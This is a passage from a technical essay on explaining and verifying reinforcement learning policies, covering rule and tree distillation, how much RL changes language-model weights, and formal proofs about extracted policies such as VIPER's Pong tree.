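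In one experiment the correct explanation is known, because the teacher was a human expert's rule for fertilising maize. The expert applies 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser at 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. INTERPRETER's program chose the same actions as the expert, but its first test is whether nitrogen minus the number of days since planting is below −17.5. Other tests subtract grain weight or biomass from nitrogen. An agronomist judged the importance of the features sensible, but a reader of the program would not easily guess that the expert was following a fixed schedule. Even for a rule this simple, 100% agreement doesn't mean that the student has recovered the teacher's reasoning.

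### Rules that exploit ties

*Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning* (Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2021) shortens the description by letting the student choose among actions that the teacher rates about equally good. It adapts CN2, an algorithm that searches for one "if … then" rule at a time. CN2 scores each rule by subtracting the label's share of the whole data set from the rule's accuracy, then multiplying the result by the share of examples the rule covers. Suppose jumping is the right label for 40 of 100 recorded states. A rule that covers 20 states, 18 of them with that label, scores 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.10. A rule that covers only 5 states and is always right scores 0.05 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.03, so CN2 chooses the broader rule.

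In the adapted version, a state can have several labels, so one rule can cover more states. A second stage runs the rules in the environment and refines them where errors hurt performance. Coppens and colleagues report that a few rules were enough to capture a policy for a Mario game.

This flexibility can make the rules less faithful, as the can-collecting robot shows. When its battery is low, searching is worth 2.35 and recharging 2.5. If the program treats a gap of 0.15 as a tie, the single rule "always search" covers both battery levels, and the description again omits that the robot never lets its battery run flat. A reader who wants to know what the teacher does should therefore check how large a difference the program ignored.

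### Regression with Shapley values

*From Explainability to Interpretability* (Li, Siddique and Cao, 2025) presents SILVER, a method that starts by explaining individual decisions with Shapley values. A Shapley value measures how much one feature contributed to an output. It is the change in the output when that feature becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. SILVER calculates these values for many states and sorts the states into as many clusters as there are actions. It then finds states on the border between clusters and fits a linear formula to them.

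For cart-pole, the rule extracted from one network is to push left if

−0.5x − 0.687ẋ − 1.09θ − θ̇ − 0.018 > 0

and right otherwise, where x and ẋ are the cart's position and velocity, and θ and θ̇ are the pole's angle and angular velocity. This rule and those from two other networks all scored the maximum of 500 over ten episodes.

The printed rules for Mountain Car show why readability is useful. With p for position and v for velocity, the first rule is to push left if 0.013p − v + 0.0033 > 0. At p = −0.5 this means pushing left when the velocity is below −0.0032, which is close to "push the way you are moving". The second rule is to push left if 0.35p − v − 0.3 > 0. In the standard version of the task, p never exceeds 0.6 and v never drops below −0.07, so the expression is at most −0.02 and the car always pushes right. The third rule, which uses 0.003p − v − 0.12, also makes the car always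 push right. An underpowered car that always pushes right never leaves the valley, yet Li and colleagues report that these two rules outperformed their networks. The formulas may contain a misprint or apply to rescaled inputs. In either case, a reader can find the problem with simple arithmetic, which would be impossible with the network's weights.

*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to Atari games with many actions. Ms. Pac-Man has nine actions, which form 36 pairs, and each pair supplies one border state. The network labels each state with the action it would choose, and the program fits a tree or a formula to these 36 examples, which is very little data for a whole game.

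In their results, rules that agreed more often with the network did not always earn a higher return. A formula for Ms. Pac-Man agreed with its network in 82.9% of states but played badly, while a tree for Road Runner agreed in only 54.7% and scored higher than the network.

### Regions with a linear rule each

Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026), in *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, divide the states into regions and give each region its own linear formula. Each region has a reference point, and a state belongs to the region whose reference point is nearest. The program begins with one region and fits its formula to the teacher's actions. It then uses the teacher's Q-function to find states where the formula's action has a low value, creates new regions there, and refits. The results are averages over 20 runs:

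| Task | Linear formulas | Student's return | Network's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation around a pit | 3.6 | 13.5 | 15.2 |
| Mountain Car with continuous force | 5.8 | 90.8 | 93.7 |
| Lunar lander | 55.9 | 154.8 | 161.8 |
| Two-legged walker | 116.7 | 226.0 | 313.0 |

Placing new regions at random gave a similar return on the lunar lander but needed 152 formulas, so the Q-function helps keep the description short. It might help more if the program measured how far the value of the student's action falls below the teacher's value, as VIPER does. The program uses only the value of the student's action, so it can treat a state where every action has a low value as one where the student copied the teacher badly.

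One of the Mountain Car students has three formulas. Near p = −0.573, the force is −1.846p + 39.945v − 1.567, with positive values pushing right. At p = −0.5 and v = 0.02, this gives a push of about 0.15 to the right, and at v = −0.02 it gives the strongest possible push to the left. Far up the right-hand slope, the third formula is a constant push to the right. By contrast, the walker's student has 117 formulas. Because the walker's state has 24 numbers, these formulas contain about 2,900 weights and constants for each motor, and the student still loses more than a quarter of the return.

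### Trees with no teacher to copy

A small decision tree trained to imitate a complicated teacher policy may use some of its few leaves on states it rarely reaches. Vos and Verwer showed this on a simulated frozen lake, a 12 × 12 grid where the agent slips in random directions and must avoid holes. The best policy often passes through the right-hand part of the grid, and VIPER's small tree used some of its leaves to copy the teacher's actions there. But the tree was too simple to follow the teacher's route, so it rarely reached that part and fell into holes on the left.

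Their alternative, OMDT, searches for the tree with the highest return without using the teacher. Its unknowns, x(s, a), represent how often the agent takes action a in state s, with later steps counting for less. The return is then a linear expression, the sum of x(s, a) times the reward. Constraints require that the frequencies fit the environment's transition probabilities and that a tree of the permitted size selects the actions. A standard solver can maximise the return under these constraints and, given enough time, prove that no better tree of that size exists.

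Vos and Verwer compared OMDT and VIPER on 13 small tasks, limiting each tree to seven splits and each run to two hours. OMDT's trees had a higher return than VIPER's on eight tasks, the same on three and a lower one on two. On the 12 × 12 lake, OMDT's tree scored 0.68 and VIPER's scored 0.19. OMDT proved its tree optimal on seven tasks. However, OMDT needs a complete table of the environment's probabilities, and the largest task had only 2,424 states.

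Other researchers train trees on reward by gradient descent. The yes-or-no questions in a tree have no useful gradient, so they replace them with gradual versions during training and convert them back at the end. Vos and Verwer tried one such method, by Silva and colleagues (2020), and left it out of their comparison because its trees did no better than random policies.

A tree trained without a teacher doesn't describe any network. It can show that a task has a short, good solution, but a network trained on the same task may have found a different one. In a three-dimensional navigation task, another program, dtcontrol, used 68 questions to copy the best policy exactly, while OMDT reached the same return with seven. Many of the 68 presumably reproduced choices that didn't affect the return. Someone who only wants a good policy can leave those questions out, but they are needed to predict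 every move of the original policy.

### Where the named features come from

Nearly all these rules refer to named quantities, such as the ball's height or the battery level. Most Atari networks receive only pixels, so a separate step must first extract these quantities. For VIPER's Pong tree, Bastani and colleagues extracted the positions and movements of the ball and paddle from the images, while the teacher network still worked from the images. The tree therefore describes which action goes with which arrangement of objects, but not how the network recognises the arrangement. If the network misreads an unusual image, no rule about the ball's position can describe the mistake.

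Kohler and colleagues read the objects' coordinates directly from the game's memory. They point out that the choice of objects limits what any rule can express. If the object list for Seaquest omits the oxygen gauge, no program can use it, and if the list for Ms. Pac-Man treats the walls as background, the program has to navigate the maze without their coordinates.

Qian and colleagues use a network to compress the image into 16 learned features. One path through their decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man tests whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, then tests features 4 and 2, and ends at action 7. The steps are easy to follow, but nobody knows what the features mean, which Qian and colleagues list as a limitation.

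### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In at least one case, named features revealed that an agent relied on an unexpected input. Kohler and colleagues describe how Delfosse and colleagues (2024) built concept-bottleneck agents for Atari games, which first translate the screen into named concepts and can base their actions only on those. In Pong, the agent's rules relied on the vertical position of the opponent's paddle instead of the ball's. The opponent follows the ball, so the two positions had a correlation of 99.9% during training, and the agent could play well by tracking either.

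Delfosse and colleagues then changed the game so that the opponent stands still after returning the ball, and many policies did much worse. To fix this, they hid the opponent and trained a new network. Kohler and colleagues found that their own Pong program also depended on the opponent, using its height in one of the program's six questions. They edited the program's text to use the ball's height instead. The edited program played the original game as well as before, and its performance did not drop in the changed game.

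The change to the game is essential evidence. As long as the heights of the ball and paddle move together, students that use one or the other agree with the teacher almost equally often, so the fitting algorithm could pick either. A rule that mentions the paddle therefore only suggests that the teacher relies on it. Testing the teacher in a game where the ball and paddle move separately can confirm that it does.

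### Faults that the student loses or adds

The main objection to extracted rules is that fitting tends to leave out rare faults, which are often what people want a description to help them find. INTERPRETER, for example, collects 100,000 states for each program. If the teacher has a fault that occurs in one state out of 100,000, and the states were independent draws, there would be a 37% chance that the sample misses it. Even if the fault appears once, a program with 32 leaves has about 3,000 examples per leaf, so the leaf outputs the normal action. The weights in VIPER help only if the state is critical according to the teacher's own Q-function, and a teacher that chooses the wrong action in a state may well have the wrong value for it too.

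The student can also add faults. VIPER's 31-node tree for the simplified Pong played perfectly in tests, but an attempt to prove that it never loses showed that when the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and may miss the ball. The network didn't have this fault, but Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether it had others.

One response is to deploy the student instead of the teacher. The rules then describe the running system completely, and it no longer matters whether the network had the same faults. Bastani and colleagues did this when they repaired their Pong tree by adding one question at the top. Kohler and colleagues did something similar in Seaquest, where the agent is rewarded for shooting enemies but not for rescuing divers. They added one line that sends the submarine up when a diver's coordinate is above zero, which raised the share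 of cases with at least one rescue from 18.6% to 98.5%.

Replacing the network with a readable student works where the student performs well enough, as on cart-pole or the simpler Atari games. On the two-legged walker, it means a large loss of performance. If a neural network still has to find the objects in the image, that part of the system remains unexplained. Someone who must predict a network that is already in use, and that no small student can replace, still needs evidence about the network itself.

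## Are reinforcement learning policies easier to compress than other networks?

The minimum length of a faithful description probably depends more on the task than on how the network was trained. Lillicrap and Kording contrast tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules can't be beaten. Nobody knows a short set of rules that produces strong play in Go, although people have long tried to write such rules down in instruction books.

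Go seems to have a long tail of useful rules, so that any small set of them leaves out a lot of information about how to play better. In Pong, by comparison, a tree of just 127 nodes scored 20 out of 21. A program could learn any of these games from reward or from positions labelled with the right move, and in tic-tac-toe the same three rules would describe perfect play either way.

Perfect Go play has, in a sense, a short description: search every possible continuation and choose a move that leads to the best result. No computer could ever carry this out, so a claim that a policy has a short description needs to include a limit on the computation required to get an action from it. The description of perfect play also doesn't capture the mistakes of a real Go network.

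### Forty thousand small policies

Kohler and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on which tasks have compact policies. They distilled trained networks for 16 tasks into about 40,000 student policies. About 35,000 of these were for classic control problems such as Mountain Car, 5,000 were for simulated robots and 400 were for Atari games. The students were linear policies, decision trees, oblique trees or small ReLU networks.

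Kohler and colleagues compared the classes by the time needed to compute an action and the size of the program, their two proxies for simulatability. They first "unfolded" every policy into step-by-step Python code, because otherwise policies of the same class got almost the same measurements even if one had far more parameters than another.

The students almost always matched their teachers on the classic control problems, but the average student fell short on the robots and Atari games. The class with the best compromise between simplicity and return varied by task, with a small network doing best on the lunar lander and a tree on Pong. Simplicity sometimes helped, since only the simpler students solved Pong, whose state consists of 20 numbers. No student solved Seaquest, whose state has 180.

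Kohler and colleagues then trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict the two measurements from attributes of the task. The forest assigns each attribute a share of the importance (the table adds up four attributes that concern reward):

| Attribute of the task | Time per action | Program size |
|---|---|---|
| Number of state variables | 80.87% | 35.52% |
| Length of the teacher's episodes | 11.39% | 9.28% |
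| Four attributes based on reward | 6.33% | 53.18% |
| Number of actions | 1.41% | 2.02% |

The number of actions hardly matters here, which is evidence against the idea that policies are easy to describe because they have few actions. But the policies had only 1 to 18 actions, so we can infer little from this about a language model that chooses among many thousands of tokens.

The 81% is less impressive than it looks because, with only 16 tasks, the forest could use almost any attribute to identify a particular task. Part of the effect also comes from the number of weights. A linear policy has one weight for each combination of state variable and action, so it has 20 × 6 = 120 weights for Pong and 180 × 18 = 3,240 for Seaquest. Extra variables slow the policy down even if they are irrelevant to the game, and many of them may be. INTERPRETER, for example, discarded most of the numbers in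 its version of Seaquest because they never changed.

The failure on Seaquest is also weaker evidence than the success on Pong, where one working student proves that a compact policy exists. A few hundred failures may only mean that the search was too short or the trees were too small.

### What the proxies leave out

Kohler and colleagues did not test people, but defend their proxies by citing earlier user studies in which people found decision trees easier to understand than models built from equations. Time per action gives the same ranking. Program size sometimes gives a different one, which they defend by citing Lipton's point about compact networks. Because the two proxies can disagree, at least one will match almost any finding about people, so this agreement is only mild support. Several of the user studies also tested classifiers, which people can understand without following a series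 of actions through an episode.

Tasks that are difficult for people are not always difficult for computers. A processor multiplies 30.830 by 0.02 about as fast as it compares two numbers, but a person with a pencil takes longer to do the multiplication. The proxies also don't depend much on whether a variable has a meaning. Renaming "oxygen" to "feature 12" doesn't change how long the program takes to run and barely changes its size. The fertiliser program in the previous section could do well on both proxies even if its reader failed to notice that the expert was following a fixed schedule.

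The proxies seem to be reasonable measures of how much work it takes to compute an action, which is all that simulatability means. They don't measure whether a reader has understood the strategy.

### Linear policies and trees for mazes

Some tasks have simple solutions. Kohler and colleagues cite Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), who used random search to find linear policies that solve tasks in MuJoCo, the simulator used for robots such as the half-cheetah. The half-cheetah has 17 state variables and 6 motors, so a linear policy for it has 102 weights and 6 constants. VIPER's tree for the same robot had 9,757 nodes. The size of a policy's description can depend greatly on the form used, so a large tree doesn't prove that the task is complicated.

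Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, prove a result for a whole family of tasks. Their mazes have d dimensions and k box-shaped obstacles, and the agent moves one unit along one axis at a time. For every such maze, they construct an oblique tree that always takes a shortest route to the goal and whose depth is

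O(log k + 2ᵈ)

which means that the depth grows at most in proportion to the expression in brackets.

In two dimensions, the construction works as follows:

1. Extend every side of every obstacle into a line across the whole plane, and draw a horizontal and a vertical line through the goal. The lines divide the plane into rectangles, each of which is either entirely free or entirely blocked.
2. Use a standard shortest-path algorithm to find the distance to the goal from every point where two lines cross.
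3. To choose a move, find the rectangle that contains the agent, and add the distance from the agent to each of its four corners to that corner's distance from the goal. Head for the corner with the smallest total.

Suppose there are 100 obstacles. They and the goal produce up to 201 lines in each direction, which makes up to 202 columns and 202 rows. Each question can halve the number of candidates, so eight questions are enough to find the column and eight more to find the row. It takes three more comparisons to pick the best of four corners, for a total of 19 questions.

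The complete tree is far less manageable, because it may need a separate branch for each of about 41,000 rectangles. Mansour and colleagues measure complexity only by depth, so their result shows that a person could trace a single decision, but not that anyone could read the whole policy. Kohler and colleagues criticise them for assuming that a policy is interpretable because it is a tree.

The 2ᵈ in the formula is the number of corners of a box with d dimensions. A ten-dimensional box has 1,024 corners, so the guarantee soon becomes useless as dimensions increase. This fits the finding that tasks with many state variables are harder to describe, but the formula gives only an upper limit, and better-designed trees might be shallower.

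A maze usually has many equally short routes, and the proof uses a convenient one. As with the trees trained without a teacher, predicting every move of a particular network could take a much larger tree, because the network may follow a different route.

### When the policy is simpler than the environment

The can-collecting robot shows that a policy can be simpler than the values behind it. Its policy is "search when high, recharge when low", while its Q-function consists of five numbers. If a search leaves the battery level unchanged with probability 0.5 instead of 0.6, all five numbers change. For example, the Q-value of searching falls from 5 to 4.8 on a high battery and from 2.35 to 1.8 on a low one. The policy stays the same because it depends only on which action has the highest value.

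Feng and Zhong (2023), in *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, study this difference for families of tasks. They compare the model (the rules by which the environment produces rewards and new states), the best policy, and that policy's value function. They count a function as simple if a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute it with a number of layers that stays fixed as the input gets longer and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially.

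In one family of problems, the model of the environment is simple but the best policy is complex. In one such puzzle, the state shows a logical formula and the truth values chosen so far, each action sets the next variable to true or false, and the agent earns a reward at the end if the formula is true. It is easy to write down the rules and to check a finished formula. But to make a good first move, the agent has to know whether some combination of the remaining values makes the formula true. With 50 variables there are about 10¹⁵ combinations, and nobody knows a method that is fast for all formulas. Strong Go policies are also long, even though the rules of Go are short.

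In the other family that Feng and Zhong construct, the model and the best policy are both simple but the value function is hard to compute. For example, the agent might have to work through a long calculation one step at a time and receive the final result as its reward. The best policy is to carry out each step correctly, but the value of the starting state is the result of the whole calculation.

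*On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a similar gap between simple environment models and complex Q-functions. *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) mainly presents tasks whose Q-function and policy need far larger networks than the environment's dynamics, but it notes that the dynamics can also be more complex than the Q-function and policy. An agent rewarded for standing still in a busy street, for example, needs only a trivial policy despite its complicated environment.

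We therefore can't infer the length of a policy from the simplicity of its environment. A network that estimates Q-values may also have to compute much more than it needs to choose actions, which would explain why a small student network can sometimes copy the actions of a very large teacher.

The theorems concern the best possible policy. In the puzzle with logical formulas, a network of practical size presumably can't play perfectly, so it must have learned a different policy. That policy could be a few rules of thumb or a long list of special cases, and we can't tell which from the theorems.

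### Image and language networks

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) reported that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to fewer than about 100,000 parameters, and that people could not understand even the compressed versions. In their view, nobody could readily convert even the simple networks that recognise handwritten digits into a form people can read. They cited Frosst and Hinton (2017), who distilled a neural network into a "soft" decision tree.

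A digit classifier has only ten possible outputs, fewer than the 18 actions in Seaquest, but its input makes it hard to describe with rules. A rule about individual pixels has to work for every position, thickness and slant of a pen stroke, and most of the patterns that matter have no names.

Lillicrap and Kording attribute the difficulty to the world that such networks have to represent, because much of what people know about it consists of separate facts. They give the example of balloons, which are made of rubber or foil and which children and clowns often carry. They also cite an estimate that a person stores about 1.5 megabytes of information when learning a language, enough to fill 500 pages at 3,000 characters per page.

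The studies above are weak evidence that training with reward makes a network easier to compress. Researchers have extracted readable rules from networks that play cart-pole and Pong but struggled to do so from networks that classify digits. However, nearly all the successful students received named variables instead of pixels, and a classifier that receives a patient's age and blood pressure can also be compressed into a short decision tree. A fair test, which none of these studies ran, would give both kinds of network inputs of similar complexity and compare the smallest students that reach the same agreement rate.

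### How much does reinforcement learning change a language model?

We can compare training signals more directly in language models, because we can train the same pretrained network further with either reward or examples. In several experiments, reinforcement learning needed a surprisingly small change to the weights.

The experiments use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Instead of adjusting every entry of a weight matrix W, the trainer keeps W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

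W′ = W + BA

At rank 1, B is a single column and A is a single row, so for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the trainer adjusts 8,192 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025) reports that rank-1 adapters did as well as full training when models learned mathematics through reinforcement learning. The adapter for a model with 8 billion parameters had 3 million parameters.

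The article attributes this to how little information the rewards contain. In one experiment, the model attempted about 10,000 problems 32 times each and received a right-or-wrong score for every attempt. Each score carries at most one bit, so the total is at most about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. The true amount is smaller because predictable scores carry less information. For example, if the model solves a problem 90% of the time, each score carries about 0.47 bits. A supervised learner, in contrast, gets information from every token of the example solutions.

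Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the change much further. Their method, TinyLoRA, finds the strongest directions in each weight matrix (U, Σ and V, from a standard decomposition of W) and adds

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vₙPₙ)Vᵀ

where the P's are small random matrices that stay fixed. Training sets only the numbers v₁ to vₙ, and many of the network's matrices can share the same ones. Thirteen such numbers take up 26 bytes. The scores below, in percent, are for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open language model, after training on hard mathematics problems:

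| Trained parameters | GSM8K (school problems) | MATH500 | AMC23 (competition) | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 64.6 | 30.0 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 54.5 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 57.5 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 62.5 | 55.2 |

Thirteen parameters thus achieved about two thirds of the average improvement from full training, and 196 achieved 87%.

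The headline result is less certain. In a separate experiment that trained only on GSM8K, Morris and colleagues report that training 13 parameters raised the score from 76% to 91%. But their table lists 88.2% for the model before training, and 76.0% for a smaller model with 3 billion parameters. If 88.2% is the right starting point, the gain is about 3 points instead of 15. This discrepancy doesn't affect the improvements on the harder tests.

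In the GSM8K experiment, supervised training reached 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, compared with 95% for reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that a supervised learner has to absorb every detail of the example solutions, including irrelevant ones, while the reward indicates which details matter. However, the reinforcement learner also trained on its own attempts, while the supervised learner copied solutions it was given. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that supervised training on the model's own outputs might behave differently.

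They also suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and training only changed its style, such as by making its answers longer. Qwen models may have seen similar problems during pretraining. Llama models, from a different developer, needed about ten times as many parameters for the same performance and barely improved with fewer than five. All the tests were in mathematics, so it is unclear whether such tiny changes could teach a model something it could not already do.

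### Sparse updates and rounding

Reinforcement learning appears to leave most of a language model's weights unchanged, even when training can update all of them. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised training. Repeating two training runs while updating only the weights that had changed the first time produced almost the same models.

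Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Language models usually run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with two or three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding removes any change smaller than about 0.00006. A typical reinforcement learning step moves a weight by about 0.000003, so a weight near 0.02 would need about 20 steps in the same direction before its rounded value changed.

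*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that about 99% of weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same. The training program also keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which the small changes add up. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) measured both copies for a model with 30 billion parameters. In one training run, 0.54% of the precise weights were unchanged after a step, while 99.3% to 99.4% of the rounded weights were unchanged across five settings. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) similarly reports that 0.4% to 0.5% of the rounded weights changed per step in a smaller model.

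These figures are for single steps, and changes accumulate over a whole run. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds that the share of unchanged weights falls as training continues. The share also depends on what counts as unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, so a weight of 0.0001 could change by 5% and still count as unchanged. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a rule suited to the number format and found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 19% after supervised training.

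Rounding may not fully explain the sparsity. Zhu and colleagues made most of it disappear by raising the learning rate, which enlarges each step, but they also found that the visible changes tend to fall on the same weights in different runs. They compared five runs that started from the same model but used different data and algorithms. In a typical matrix, about 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with about 44% expected by chance. They conclude that the pretrained model steers the changes towards certain weights, and that rounding then hides the smaller changes elsewhere.

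It is also doubtful that reward itself causes the difference from supervised training. Mukherjee and colleagues also found sparse updates after supervised training on a model's own successful answers, and they attribute the sparsity mainly to learning from text that the model was already likely to produce. Miahi and Belilovsky emphasise the small steps that reinforcement learning needs to remain stable. Supervised training with similar data and equally small steps might well produce similarly sparse updates.

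### Why a small change is not a small policy

The 13 numbers describe how the trained model differs from the original, and they are useless without it. To reproduce the policy, one needs the original 7.6 billion weights, which take up about 15 gigabytes, as well as TinyLoRA's fixed random matrices. If L stands for the length of a description, then

L(trained policy) ≤ L(original model) + L(change)

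and the first term on the right is more than 500 million times as large as the second. A small change makes the trained policy easy to describe only for someone who can already describe the original model.

A small change in the weights can also cause a large change in behaviour. In the linear Mountain Car policy from the first section, changing one of the nine numbers, the constant in the score for "push right", from 0.054 to 5 makes the car push right in every state it can reach, so it never leaves the valley. A reader can see why, because each number in that policy has a clear role. But each of TinyLoRA's 13 numbers acts on many matrices at once, through random combinations of directions, so a reader who knew all of them could not tell from them which answers would change.

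Sparse updates don't make the policy much easier to compress either. If reinforcement learning changed only 5% of the weights in a model of this size, that would still be about 380 million numbers. Every answer would also depend on the unchanged weights, so the changed ones would not form a separate, smaller policy.

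## What can be proved about a policy?

A proof can cover infinitely many states, while testing covers only the states someone tried. A proved property, such as "the policy never lets the battery run flat", usually describes only a small part of the policy's behaviour, but it has no exceptions as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

A proof about behaviour over time needs a policy, a model of the environment and a specification. The model gives the possible next states after each action, and the specification states precisely what must be proved. For the can-collecting robot, the specification could be that the battery never runs flat. In the model, this can happen only during a search that starts on a low battery. The policy "search when high, recharge when low" never makes such a search, so the battery never runs flat. If a search could also drain a full battery, the same policy would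 violate the specification, so the property depends on both the policy and the environment.

### Correctness, stability and robustness

Bastani and colleagues verified three kinds of property for trees extracted with VIPER: correctness, stability and robustness. Correctness depends on the task, but it usually means that the system never enters an unsafe state from any permitted starting state. Stability means that the system settles into a target state from every starting state in some region around it. A policy is ε-robust at a given state if it chooses the same action in every state whose features each differ from that state's by at most ε.

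Robustness needs no model of the environment, and for a linear policy we can calculate it by hand. At position p = −0.5 and velocity v = 0.02, the linear Mountain Car policy from the first section pushes right. The score for "push right" minus the score for "push left" is

−1.732p + 39.067v − 0.521 ≈ 1.126

If p and v can each change by up to ε, this difference falls by at most (1.732 + 39.067)ε, so it stays positive as long as ε is below about 0.028. The same calculation for "no push" gives a limit of 0.045, so the policy is robust up to the smaller limit, about 0.028. A change of that size is large for velocity, which never exceeds 0.07 in either direction, but tiny for position, so a single limit means little unless the features have comparable units.

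Robustness also doesn't imply that the action is good. For example, a policy that always pushes right is robust everywhere, but it never gets the car out of the valley.

Verification of image classifiers mostly concerns robustness, because nobody can write a formula that picks out images of cats. When a policy has named state variables, it is easy to write a formula for a property such as "the car stays 20 metres from the vehicle ahead". Policies can be easier to describe than other networks in this respect, but the advantage comes from the named variables and the model of the environment rather than from training on reward.

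### From a tree to a formula

Bastani and colleagues' simplified Pong is an example of how a program can check whether a policy is correct. A ball bounces around a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and a paddle at the bottom has to keep it in play. The state consists of the ball's position (x, y), the two components of its velocity and the paddle's position, five numbers in all. The paddle extends 4 units to either side of its centre.

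Between bounces, each new state is a linear function of the old one. For example, the new x is the old x plus the horizontal velocity. When the ball hits a wall, one component of its velocity changes sign, which is also linear. Such dynamics are called piecewise linear. A decision tree suits them well because each leaf covers a set of states defined by simple inequalities and assigns them all the same action. Combining the leaves with the ball's different movements divides the states into regions S₁ to S_k, each with a single linear rule for the next state.

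A game can last forever but a formula must be finite, so Bastani and colleagues proved a claim about only 40 steps: if the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, it will be there again at some point in that time. Because this holds for every such start, it applies again after each return, so the paddle never misses. They assumed that the ball moves up or down by at least 1 unit per step, so 40 steps are enough for it to fall 20 units and rise 20.

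The formula has this form:

(start in the upper half) and (steps 1 to 40 all follow the rules) ⇒ (upper half at step 1, or step 2, … or step 40)

The solver Z3 then looks for a counterexample, meaning a starting state and 40 legal steps that never bring the ball back to the upper half. The formula consists of linear equations and inequalities joined by "and" and "or", which standard solvers can handle exactly. If no counterexample exists, the policy is correct. Otherwise, the solver returns the numbers for one, which anyone can use to replay the lost game.

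### The losing start in Pong

VIPER's 31-node tree for this game earned the maximum return in 50 test games, but Z3 found the losing start described earlier, near the edge of the screen. Even if 1% of starts led to a loss, 50 games with random starts would include none of them about 60% of the time.

Bastani and colleagues found two ways to repair the system. They could add the extra question at the top of the tree, which selects a safer action in the region where the tree had chosen badly, or keep the tree as it was and lengthen the paddle from 8 to 9 units. With either change, Z3 proved that no losing start remained, and every verification took less than five seconds. Lengthening the paddle changes the environment rather than the policy, so it is an option only when the designer can change the environment.

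The losing start did not affect the original network, so the fault came from the tree. The final proof covers only the repaired tree, so it does not apply to the policy in use if the network stays in control. Extending the proof to the network would require proving that the network chooses the same action as the tree in every relevant state, or that every disagreement is harmless. That would mean verifying the network itself, which the tree was meant to avoid.

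### Proofs about the cart and pole

Bastani and colleagues also verified their three-node cart-pole tree. They proved that the pole never leans too far if all four state variables start within 0.05 of zero, but only for the first ten steps of a 200-step test episode, because the task doesn't break easily into repeating stretches as Pong does. The physics isn't linear, so they used a linear approximation. Z3 completed the proof in 1.5 seconds.

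To prove stability, they used a Lyapunov function, which works like a measure of energy. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else in a region, and it falls along every path the system can take there towards the target. For example, a policy might move an object towards a target at a speed equal to its distance s from the target. Then s changes at the rate −s, and V = s² changes at the rate −2s². Since V falls whenever s is not zero, the object must settle at the target.

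Neither the tree nor the network trained to keep the pole up was stable, although both earned a perfect return. The reward depended only on keeping the pole from falling, so a policy could let it wobble forever. Bastani and colleagues had to extract a new tree from a different teacher, a standard control method with its own guarantee of stability. An optimisation program took 3.9 seconds to prove that this tree was stable from any start with all four variables within 0.03 of the target. The proof again used an approximation of the physics, but a more accurate one. A method that checked small cells of the state space one at a time ran for over ten minutes and covered only 10⁻¹⁵ of the volume.

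### How long it takes to verify a network

A program finds a tree's robustness at a state by measuring the distance to the nearest point of every leaf with a different action and taking the smallest distance. In 2018, this took just under 2.9 seconds for each of five random states with VIPER's 769-node tree for Atari Pong. The 7,967-node tree extracted with DAgger took 36 to 40 seconds per state.

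Bastani and colleagues tested a neural network at the same five states with Reluplex, one of the best network verifiers at the time. Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for four of them and timed out after an hour on the fifth. It located the nearest change of action only to within 0.1, compared with 0.00001 for the tree. However, this network was trained separately on the named features, whereas the tree's teacher played from pixels. Kohler and colleagues point out that trees and networks need different verification software, so such timings partly reflect the software.

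Still, networks can be expected to take longer to verify than trees. Each ReLU unit is either active or at zero, so a network with 32 units can have up to 2³², or about 4.3 billion, combinations, each with a different linear function, while the Pong tree has only 385 leaves. Network verifiers avoid checking most of these combinations by calculating the range of each unit's sum over the states in question. If the sum can't change sign, the unit has only one case to check.

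Verifiers have improved greatly since 2018. The annual competition VNN-COMP, which began in 2020, regularly includes the aircraft collision avoidance networks on which Reluplex was first tested, each with five inputs and 300 hidden units. Current tools can also check whether small changes to a single image alter the output of a classifier with millions of weights. To prove that a neural policy is stable, researchers now often train a second network as the Lyapunov function and use a verifier to check it over a whole region. Most of these proofs concern systems with few state variables, such as pendulums and simple models of drones.

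### Which questions are hard in principle

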